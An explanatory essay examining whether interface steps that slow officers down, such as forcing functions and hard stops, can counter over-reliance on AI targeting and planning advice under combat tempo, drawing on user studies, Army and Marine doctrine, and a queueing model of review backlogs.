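# Do Interface Designs That Slow Users Down Survive Combat Tempo in Command Posts?

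## Command posts, AI advice and designs that slow the user down

A command post is where a military commander and staff direct their forces. It may be a few tents and vehicles in the field, a compartment on a ship, or a permanent headquarters far from the fighting. The staff gather reports, keep a shared picture of friendly and enemy units, work out options and turn the commander's choice into orders. Much of the material they use now comes from software that sorts intelligence or recommends an action, and some of it is text written by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

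Such software is sometimes wrong, and its users often trust it more than they should. One remedy is a friction-adding design, an interface feature that deliberately makes an officer answer a question, wait, or confirm a check before acting on the advice. These features take time and annoy people. A command post in combat has little time to spare because of operational tempo, the rate at which a force must make and carry out decisions, so a step that works well in a laboratory may have no effect a few days into a war.

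### The staff and their software

Staffs divide the work by function. Intelligence officers study the enemy, operations officers run the current fight, planners prepare the next one, and targeting officers match weapons to targets. A military lawyer (in American forces, a judge advocate) advises on what the law allows. The staff works in shifts and follows a daily cycle of briefings and reports that soldiers call the battle rhythm.

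A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a human makes the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask the system for targets, and it returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. Then new intelligence shows that the target is about to move. The analyst asks again, only for aircraft already overhead, and the system recommends a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a revised estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and the judge advocate must now quickly weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians.

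A designer could add a step before the analyst sees the ranking, before the strike options appear, or before the commander approves. No weapons policy requires this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a mistaken assumption that such systems leave human judgement intact.

### Maven and GenAI.mil

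The American military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video, and the user's map shows each one in a yellow box. The user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

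Language models, a newer addition, let analysts question the data in ordinary language, search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and develop possible courses of action. CSIS cites an unnamed intelligence official's estimate that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and manpower. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, a comparison that does not count errors.

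The 2026 war with Iran greatly expanded the use of Maven. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, and quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, crediting the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), all the US combatant commands use the system, and it is spreading into logistics, readiness and budgeting. The user count therefore includes many people who never see a target, and it does not show how many users read language-model advice.

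Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claims that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That averages about 14 seconds a strike. Sankar is a vendor describing his own product, and planners may well handle strikes in batches, but the figure gives an idea of how little time there would be for an added step.

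The language models inside Maven have changed too. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over the company's limits on military use. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Maven's users had moved to other models, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A check that slows users down to catch one model's usual mistakes may miss the next model's.

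GenAI.mil is a different sort of tool, a portal to commercial chatbots for the whole department. The War Department, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, both cleared for sensitive but unclassified material (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Most of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which reports 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. Three weeks later, the figure was more than 2 million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Users include field formations such as the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps, whose work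 a Pentagon task force has been streamlining (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). By April 2026, staff had also used the portal to create 100,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*). More is coming for command posts in particular, as the January 2026 AI strategy includes a project on agents for battle management (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

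Command posts receive AI advice as targeting options on classified networks and as drafts and summaries on unclassified ones. In both cases, leaders are pushing for more use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to make AI part of the daily battle rhythm. One official told Vincent that the team was under an "edict" to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Like a design that adds friction, the edict imposes a compulsory step, but it requires people to use AI rather than check its output.

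### Over-trust and fluent text

Over-trust means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alert, for example when a missile launcher goes unnoticed because no yellow box appeared around it. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice. Designs that slow the user down mostly address errors of commission, because the added step has to be attached to a piece of advice.

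More accurate software does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues' own experiment was more encouraging. In it, 236 West Point cadets did a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and their trust was better calibrated than that of comparable members of the public. But the experiment was a survey with a median length of twelve minutes, taken for a little course credit, so it is weak evidence of how tired officers would respond to a page of confident prose.

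Prose makes it easier to over-trust AI. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking inside it, but can't check a claim that a convoy is carrying ammunition unless the source comes with it. Readers treat clear, well-organised writing as a sign of knowledge because people usually need some knowledge of a subject to write that way, but language models write just as smoothly when the facts are wrong. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods, which don't put the user on guard as an obvious failure would. A good summary also combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect operators to verify less when this happens.

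Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite a study by Choi and colleagues in which language-model suggestions made expert annotators 133.5 per cent faster. The suggestions also shifted the experts' decisions towards the model's and led them to overlook several rare but important concepts. The annotators were civilians labelling text, but sorting reports, a similar task, is a fair part of an intelligence section's work.

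### Three mechanisms for slowing the user

Chen and Gero found 73 designs in 24 recent papers on interfaces that deliberately interrupt their users. They sorted the designs by what the user has to do differently, and most fell under three mechanisms. The command-post examples below are illustrations, not known features of Maven or GenAI.mil.

*Eliciting the user's contribution* means asking the user for information, reasoning or judgement that ordinary use would not require. In one of the six chatbots that Chen and Gero built, users had to write their own tentative answer before the model replied. A targeting analyst might have to type what a building appears to be, and the date of the newest picture of it, before the software shows its label. A design that requires thought in this way is called a cognitive forcing function.

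*Restricting access* delays or withholds something the user could otherwise have immediately. One chatbot hid its reply behind a cover that opened for 15 seconds at a time. At a command post, a strike request could stay locked until the officer opens the source imagery or a second officer signs.

*Reshaping output* changes what the system presents. One chatbot gave a single sentence per turn, and another replied only with questions. A planning tool could present two courses of action with the evidence against each and let the staff rank them.

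This classification applies fairly easily to military software because it describes what happens at the screen, regardless of the user. The experiment's finding that all six designs added workload and time is harder to apply, because it comes from 24 people doing short writing tasks.

Chen and Gero counted friction as productive when it directed the user's effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the model's text, and they discarded designs that people could bypass too easily. One chatbot that required prompts of at least 20 words still needed an extra filter, because users could meet the word count by padding. This problem arose while they were refining a prototype, without the pressure of an enemy or a deadline.

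### Soft warnings, hard stops and the word "friction"

A soft warning is one the user can dismiss, such as a box noting that the imagery is 90 days old, with a button marked "continue". A hard stop blocks the action until the user meets a condition or someone with authority lifts it. Ignoring a soft warning takes one click, so its effect depends on the user's attention. Users can't ignore a hard stop, so under pressure they press whoever can lift it or look for another route. An override means going ahead despite a warning or a block, by a route the system allows.

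Calling these designs "friction" makes them harder to recommend in a headquarters. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used the word for whatever makes simple things difficult in war, such as bad weather, exhausted men and late orders. Military writers have kept that sense, and many officers see friction as a fault that a good staff removes. Chen and Gero treat it as a resource for designers. An engineer who offers a commander more friction will have to explain why, particularly in a department whose AI chief sums up the task, in Defense One, as "making better decisions faster".

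### How a design fails, and how to count the loss

A friction-adding design survives if it is still present, switched on, carried out in earnest and able to change decisions. A feature can sit on the screen for years and meet only the first of these conditions. It helps to write the conditions as a chain of probabilities:

> share of wrong advice caught = P(step fires on wrong advice) × P(still switched on) × P(done in earnest) × P(doing it changes the decision)

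Here "fires" means that the step, as designed, applies to the piece of advice. The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Out of 100 pieces of wrong advice, the step fires for 80. It is still switched on for nine-tenths of those, or 72. Officers carry it out in earnest in half of those cases, or 36, and it changes their minds in half of these, or 18 (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18). The other 82 errors get past the step, even though none of the individual rates looks disastrous.

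Each of the five ways in which a design can fail acts on one of the factors.

| Way of failing | What happens | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked through | The user dismisses or completes the step without thought | Done in earnest |
| Worked around | The user avoids the step by another route, or meets it only in form, for instance by pasting the same sentence into every box | Done in earnest |
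| Switched off | A user, a unit or an administrator disables the step | Still switched on |
| Waived | Someone in authority decides that the step need not be done | Still switched on |
| Designed out | A later version of the software no longer contains the step | Fires on wrong advice |

In this chain, getting officers to do the step in earnest more often would also help more than perfecting the trigger. A trigger that fired on all 100 errors would raise the result only from 0.18 to 0.225. If officers did the step in earnest 80 per cent of the time, up from 50, the result would rise to 0.288.

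Each factor is conditional on those before it. The second factor is therefore the chance that the step is on when the advice is wrong and the step should apply. Suppose that 90 per cent of command posts keep the step on, but that the busiest ones, where most of the wrong advice turns up, are the most likely to disable it. The step might then be on for only 60 per cent of the errors it was meant to catch, which a survey of quiet headquarters would not reveal. The correct second factor is 0.6, and the share caught drops to 0.12, even if the later factors stay the same.

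The chain leaves out correct advice that an officer rejects after being made to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues give a military example of this error, known as algorithm aversion: in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. The chain also leaves out the time officers spend on the step when the advice is right, which with a good system is most of the time.

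## What the added steps achieve and cost in experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the added step appears and participants cannot switch it off, so experiments do not test two of the ways a design fails in a headquarters. They do measure whether people take the step seriously, whether doing it changes their decisions, how much time it takes, and how much it reduces their goodwill.

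### Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no better score

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Online workers looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended replacements and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, so a person who looked carefully at the plate could catch the mistake.

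The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom worked with two different designs. In the two simple designs, the recommendation appeared at once with an explanation, and one also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The other three designs were cognitive forcing functions. In one, people gave their own answer first and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some people worked without AI.

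When the AI was wrong, people using the simple designs followed its choice of ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using the forcing functions. The added steps thus prevented a quarter of the bad acceptances (16 out of 64). People using the forcing functions found the right ingredient in 27 per cent of these cases, compared with 8 per cent for those using the simple designs and 49 per cent for those without any AI. The forcing functions therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

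The three forcing functions did not differ measurably from one another. That is odd if they work by making people think, because a person can sit through a 30-second wait without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own guess while they waited. The experiment may also have been too small to detect differences between the three. Whether they differ matters in a command post because a click takes almost no time, while a 30-second wait may mean losing a target.

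Overall, people identified the right ingredient about as often with forcing functions (57 per cent of the time) as with the simple designs (56 per cent). The advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised the total by nearly five points. It rose by one, which means that people did worse on meals where the advice was right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that their score on those meals was about 67 per cent with forcing functions, against 72 per cent with the simple designs.

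The meal quiz counted the two kinds of mistake equally, but they are not equally serious in targeting. A commander might accept missing a few real launchers to avoid hitting one school, and would then find the forcing functions useful even if they left the total score unchanged. A unit defending itself against incoming missiles might instead accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real one.

Buçinca and colleagues also split their participants at the median on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. With forcing functions, over-reliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent among high scorers and from 50 to 37 per cent among low scorers, though chance could explain the second drop. Both are relative drops of about a quarter. The difference between the groups was clearer in the full decision, which meant choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When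 the AI was wrong, high scorers got both right 11 per cent of the time with a forcing function and 2 per cent without, compared with 6 and 3 per cent for low scorers. The researchers conclude that forcing functions help people who like thinking hard more than they help others. The evidence is suggestive, but they tested each group separately and did not compare the two gains directly.

### Reviewing a language model's plan

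A question about a meal has a best answer, and the AI's advice on it fits on one line. Language models give staffs longer material, often a plan followed by a draft that carries it out. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans and drafts. Their study comes closest to the review of a proposed course of action, but its 214 participants were civilians recruited online, who did tasks such as condensing a news article or tidying up council minutes.

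Each participant reviewed five plans and drafts that the researchers had prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the five contained a seeded error, a mistake planted to measure how often people catch it. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps. Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, from a short list or in their own words. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the seeded errors.

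The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that asking about assumptions works better than asking about failure. The researchers describe the assumptions question as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance, but the experiment is weak evidence that either question works better than a plain button.

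A statistical model in the appendix makes the result even less clear. It estimates accuracy at 33 per cent in the assumptions group and 52 per cent in the control group, whereas the main results rank the assumptions group first. It also estimates higher accuracy on flawed work than on sound work, again the opposite of the main results. Both reversals would make sense if the model had counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case it would favour the assumptions question. The paper doesn't explain the conflict.

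Doing both exercises gave no measurable advantage over doing one, and participants found the combination more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the second exercise divided people's attention without making them more likely to find the fault, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, an organisation that responds to each mistake by adding another question to the screen could slow its users down without helping them catch more errors.

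Using the assumptions question in a command post raises another difficulty. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about each step, and the researchers prepared the plans in advance. Software that produces plans on demand would also have to write its questions on demand. If the same model wrote both, a misunderstanding that led to a flawed plan could also lead to a question that fails to expose the flaw.

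### The price in time and effort

Chen and Gero, whose six friction designs all raised workload, also timed the work. Their 24 participants wrote answers of 50 to 80 words with each design, with an ordinary chatbot and with no AI. An answer took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. The slowest design, which had the 20-word minimum and also limited the reply to about half the prompt's length, added 3.41 minutes, more than doubling the time. The chatbot that replied only with questions added 2.96 minutes.

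Average times for all six designs were also longer than for writing without AI. This result may not carry over to heavier work, because 60 words are easy to write unaided and an analyst with hundreds of reports to summarise can't easily do without the software. It does suggest that when users have a quick manual alternative, a tool can add only a limited number of steps before it becomes slower than working by hand.

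Some participants got around the length rule despite the filter against padding. One added strings of single letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted the model's earlier text into new prompts. One participant using the design that revealed the reply for 15 seconds at a time stopped depending on the reply and said, "I just wrote it myself." The participants were volunteers in a one-hour study with no deadline.

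In return for the effort, people felt more strongly that the writing was their own, and with five of the six designs they remembered it better. After using the ordinary chatbot, they scored 0.38 out of 1 when asked to recall what they had written. The question-only chatbot raised the score by 0.40, bringing it close to the 0.88 they reached after writing alone. Better recall could help an officer who must defend a recommendation at the next briefing. Chen and Gero's study provides a good deal of evidence about the burden of friction, but it did not measure whether anyone caught an error in the model's text, so it provides no direct evidence about how well friction protects against bad advice.

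The exception on recall was the design in which users wrote a tentative answer before the model replied. It was also the least frustrating of the six. Chen and Gero suspect that once people had given their own view, they adopted the model's finished prose without much thought. A staff officer could do the same, typing a sensible first assessment and then forwarding the model's paragraph.

### People do not always like what helps them

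In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than the simple designs (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their trust in the AI and wish to use it again were slightly but not significantly lower on average. Correlations give stronger evidence of a conflict between what users like and what helps them. When the AI was wrong, the people who liked and trusted the system most did worst. Participants who scored high on need for cognition appeared to gain the most from forcing functions, yet they trusted them less than the simple designs and were less keen to use them. Low scorers' ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of design.

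Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Participants rated the combined exercise as more helpful than either exercise alone, although it gave no measurable benefit over the assumptions question. Perhaps doing more work made the review feel more thorough. The researchers also describe the what-if question as seeming more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question.

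A military software team that relies on user surveys could therefore make the mistake of removing a step that catches errors because officers find it tiresome, or of keeping a longer one because it feels rigorous. To tell which steps work, the team would need to know how often people accept wrong advice with and without each one, which satisfaction scores don't measure.

### Adding a clock

Unlike the experiments described so far, the one in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) put participants under time pressure. They played a game in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best, some were wrong, and sometimes another was acceptable but second-best. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time,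 a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then kept counting into negative numbers without cutting anyone off. Some people saw the AI's recommendation straight away, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

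| | Advice first, no timers | Advice first, timers | Own answer first, no timers | Own answer first, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (agreeing with wrong or second-best advice) | 41% | 59% | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 | 79 | 55 |
| Accuracy (half a mark for second-best) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first much more likely to accept bad recommendations. The increase was smaller among people who answered first, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal. The difference in over-reliance between the two designs was not significant without timers, but with timers it grew to 15 points and became significant. This is the best experimental argument for keeping a forcing function when work speeds up, because answering first made the most difference to people who were short of time.

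Answering before seeing the advice added three seconds per puzzle without timers and 14 seconds with them. At those speeds, a hurried person gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes when the advice comes first and about 22 when answering first. Accuracy per puzzle was almost the same, so people who answered first solved fewer puzzles in total. Part of the reason may be that people who have already worked out an answer pay less attention to good advice, a risk Swaroop and colleagues cite from earlier research.

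Their first experiment had 159 participants, who worked in four five-minute blocks with timers in alternate blocks. Its results on reliance were weaker, as the rise in over-reliance when advice came first, from 51 to 56 per cent, was not significant. But people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it disappeared. If staffs behave the same way, officers may keep working fast after a busy night, even when they have time to check.

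People who over-relied in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles done under time pressure, answering first raised these people's accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent but gave the others no clear gain, which is an argument for adding the step selectively. Need for cognition did not reliably predict who would over-rely, so a personality questionnaire would be a poor way to identify them.

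The effect of time pressure may depend on which part of the work is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues discuss a study by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before they saw the AI's advice. Cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but cutting the time for reconsidering usually made people rely on the AI less. An officer who has to enter an assessment and then has three seconds to compare it with the software's may keep the first assessment whether the software's advice is good or bad.

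In the alien puzzles, all the information needed to check the AI was on the screen, and its explanation pointed to a single symptom that people could look up. Language-model advice often can't be checked this quickly, and a summary of 40 intelligence reports is one example. Swaroop and colleagues also note that unfamiliar logic puzzles make people think carefully anyway, which may have reduced the forcing function's effect.

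*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice on pathology images, found a similar pattern of reliance. It measured how far people moved towards the AI's suggestion, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully). Across 28 participants, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The measure covers good advice as well as bad, so the increase doesn't by itself mean more mistakes.

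### When working alone first backfires

The most troubling result for forcing functions comes from *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), in which 393 people read documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and wrote an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. This task is much closer to a staff officer's work than choosing medicines for fictional aliens. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot during the first third, during the last third, throughout, or not at all.

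Given 30 minutes, people who began by working alone wrote better essays than people who had the chatbot from the start, but given 10 minutes, they wrote worse ones. A forcing function that requires an officer's own answer before showing the model's imposes roughly the same sequence, so it could improve a plan for next week but damage one due in ten minutes.

People who had the chatbot from the start did not write much better essays in 30 minutes than in 10. Given 30 minutes, they also remembered less of the documents than people who had started without it. Relaxing a deadline may therefore achieve little unless something also prompts people to use the time to read for themselves. Participants were poor judges of these effects, since their ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied between conditions.

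Zhi and colleagues scored the essays mainly on the quantity and quality of their arguments. They did not test how many people accepted false statements planted in the chatbot's replies. People who work alone first might still catch more errors, even in ten minutes, but write weaker essays.

The results from the alien game and the essays may differ because the deadlines were different. Hurried players could spend 14 more seconds on a puzzle and finish fewer puzzles. Essay writers had a single task with a fixed end, so working alone first left them less time with the chatbot. Those who had 10 minutes and late access could use it for only a little over three. Command posts face both kinds of deadline. A targeting cell works through a queue, so a forcing function would delay its later targets. A planning team has one order to finish by a set hour, and the added steps could make that order worse.

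### Cadets with ten seconds to look

Only one of these studies, Kahn and colleagues' survey of West Point cadets, used military participants. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. They answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

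In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 per cent of trials.

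Military training could plausibly explain the cadets' lower rate, but the comparison can't establish this because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). This is sensible if the description is accurate. But in a system like Maven, where the language model may change within months, a label based on tests of the previous model could encourage unwarranted trust in the new one.

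Every participant in the survey answered before seeing any advice. This requirement was a forcing function and may have contributed to the low error rates, but the survey had no version without it for comparison. The ten-second limit also did not reproduce operational tempo, and a cadet who ran out of time lost nothing. The survey therefore provides little evidence of what the same cadets would do as officers in combat, with more targets arriving while they checked the first.

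### Conditions that none of these studies tested

None of these studies tested a trained staff working together. Participants made decisions alone, whereas officers in a command post pass work to one another and may assume a colleague has already checked it. The longest sessions lasted about an hour, but over a 12-hour shift people tire and may stop noticing a step they have completed hundreds of times.

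Delay had no serious consequences in the alien game either, since a slow player could lose at most a three-dollar bonus. In a command post, staff know that a minute spent checking can let a launcher move or leave a unit under fire.

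## How a few added seconds become a backlog

The delay caused by a minute's checking depends on what else is waiting. An officer with one report and an hour to read it can easily answer an extra question, but in a busy cell the same question delays every item behind it. American doctrine on how staffs should use time mostly favours speed, though with more reservations than its reputation suggests.

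### Speed and haste in American doctrine

The U.S. Army's full planning method, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. A staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, war-games them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one and writes the order. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) says that, as a rule, a headquarters may use at most one-third of the available time for these steps and must leave the rest to subordinate units, which have their own planning to do. The guide also suggests first setting aside a quarter of the time for contingencies, which would give a headquarters with 24 hours' notice six hours to plan. If a division, a brigade and a battalion each use a full third of the time left to them, the companies below them get less than a third of the original time.

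Major Joe Perez of the Center for Army Lessons Learned applies the rule to a company in *Planning in a Time Constrained Environment* (2025). A captain who must move in three hours has one hour to plan: five minutes to receive the mission and warn the platoons, 25 to make a tentative plan, 20 to complete it and ten to issue the order. A 30-second question would fit easily into the 25 minutes. Perez recommends that the captain turn the map around at that stage, because an unfamiliar view helps a tired planner imagine how the enemy will fight. This is close to a cognitive forcing function. Perez says these shortcuts should not replace detailed planning when there is time for it.

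Once an operation is under way, staffs often switch to the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. They compare the situation with the order, work out what kind of decision the change requires, then develop, validate and carry out a course of action. Their goal is a timely and effective solution rather than the best one, which they would look for in the full process, according to the doctrine extract in The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*. Leaders rely on experience and skip the formal comparison of options.

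When staffs hurry, they also lose that comparison as a check on bad advice. According to the U.S. Army guide, developing only one course of action saves the most time but is reserved for severe time pressure. Even in the rapid process, before carrying out a new plan, each staff section considers whether it is feasible and how the enemy might react. If the plan will not work, the chief of staff or chief of operations changes it or develops another. This check closely resembles the what-if question in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, where the group that answered it accepted flawed AI work most often. The habit of war-gaming therefore may not catch a language model's mistakes.

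The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), which the Corps still lists as current, makes a more general case for deciding and acting faster than an adversary. Its chapter *Command and Control Theory* starts from the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster gains a little more each time, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. The advantage depends on speed relative to the enemy, so a delay of 30 seconds in every cycle could be serious against an equally fast opponent but unimportant against one that takes hours to react.

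The same chapter says Marines should be willing to wait when a situation calls for patience, since the aim is "not merely rapid action, but also meaningful action". It also warns that people who receive information second-hand lose their sense of how reliable it is, especially when the display is impressive. This warning predates language models by decades, but it applies well to a polished summary of reports that the reader has not seen.

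ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's 2019 manual on mission command, takes a similar position. A subordinate who is unsure whether to call the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, if the action fits the commander's intent. The opportunity may pass while a commander waits for perfect intelligence, but risking the force without a reasonable level of information is gambling, which commanders should avoid. The manual also quotes a 1941 predecessor, which held that inaction and neglect of opportunities deserve more severe censure than an error of judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that most people do the opposite and blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. The Army has good reasons to correct for this on a battlefield, but the correction means that an officer who holds up a strike to question the software may feel more exposed to blame than one who acts on bad advice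 in good faith.

Staffs also rush when there is no enemy pressure. In the U.S. Army's *Planning*, an observer of newly formed staffs complains that they jump straight to courses of action. But the Army's planning manual proposes spending 30 per cent of the time on analysing the mission and 20 per cent on developing options. More time would not necessarily lead such a staff to check more.

### The pace of targeting with Maven

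According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite a 2024 study of Maven by Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the 18th Airborne Corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. That figure may refer to labour rather than elapsed time, because the corps used 20 people, compared with 2,000 in the Iraq war cell, which is the same ratio. In the 2026 Iran war, Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, according to press reports cited by Kahn and colleagues.

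The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days is an average of about 14 an hour, day and night. An extra 30 seconds on each would have added less than three hours of work a day across the whole command. That seems negligible compared with savings of hours or days on a single target.

But faster software also gives people more candidate targets to review, and they don't read any faster. The strike count leaves out the candidates they rejected. If reviewers looked at two candidates for each target struck, they had more than 28 to review an hour. The command surely divided this work among many people, but each could still have had a queue.

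### A queue with little slack

Consider a single reviewing cell where items arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for how long an item spends there on average, including both the wait and the review:

> mean time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the number of items arriving per hour, and μ (mu) is the number the cell can review per hour. Suppose 20 items arrive each hour and a review takes 2.4 minutes on average. The cell can review 25 an hour, so an item spends on average 1/(μ − λ) = 1/(25 − 20) of an hour in the cell, or 12 minutes.

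If every item gets an added 30-second step, reviews take 2.9 minutes, the cell can review about 20.7 items an hour, and the average time rises to about 87 minutes. With 40 added seconds, the cell can review about 19.6 items an hour while 20 arrive, so the backlog grows without limit. The threshold is 36 added seconds, where the cell's capacity equals the arrival rate.

| Added step | Review work arriving per hour | Mean time in the system | Targets still in place when the review ends |
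|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 83% |
| 30 seconds on one item in ten | 49 minutes | about 13 minutes | 82% |
| 30 seconds on every item | 58 minutes | about 87 minutes | 41% |
| 40 seconds on every item | 61 minutes | grows without limit | falls towards zero |

The jump occurs because the added step uses up most of the cell's spare time (second column). Without the step, the cell has 12 spare minutes an hour to catch up after several items arrive together or one takes unusually long. With 30 seconds added to every item, it has two. The last column is based on the assumptions that each target stays put for a random time averaging one hour, and that the cell works in order of arrival without knowing which targets have left. In this example, the 30-second step halves the number of targets that the cell clears in time.

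The formula assumes that arrivals are independent and keep the same average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that the cell never rests. If the added step takes exactly 30 seconds every time, a more exact formula gives 74 minutes instead of 87. Both figures are long-run averages, and a cell that began a 12-hour shift with nothing waiting would reach only about half the 87 minutes by the end. With 40 added seconds, the backlog also builds slowly, by about ten items a day.

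Other assumptions make the example too optimistic. Detections tend to come in batches, for instance after a satellite pass, which lengthens the wait. Language-model output may also lengthen it if it makes review times vary more, since a reviewer can accept one summary at a glance and spend 20 minutes tracing the sources of the next.

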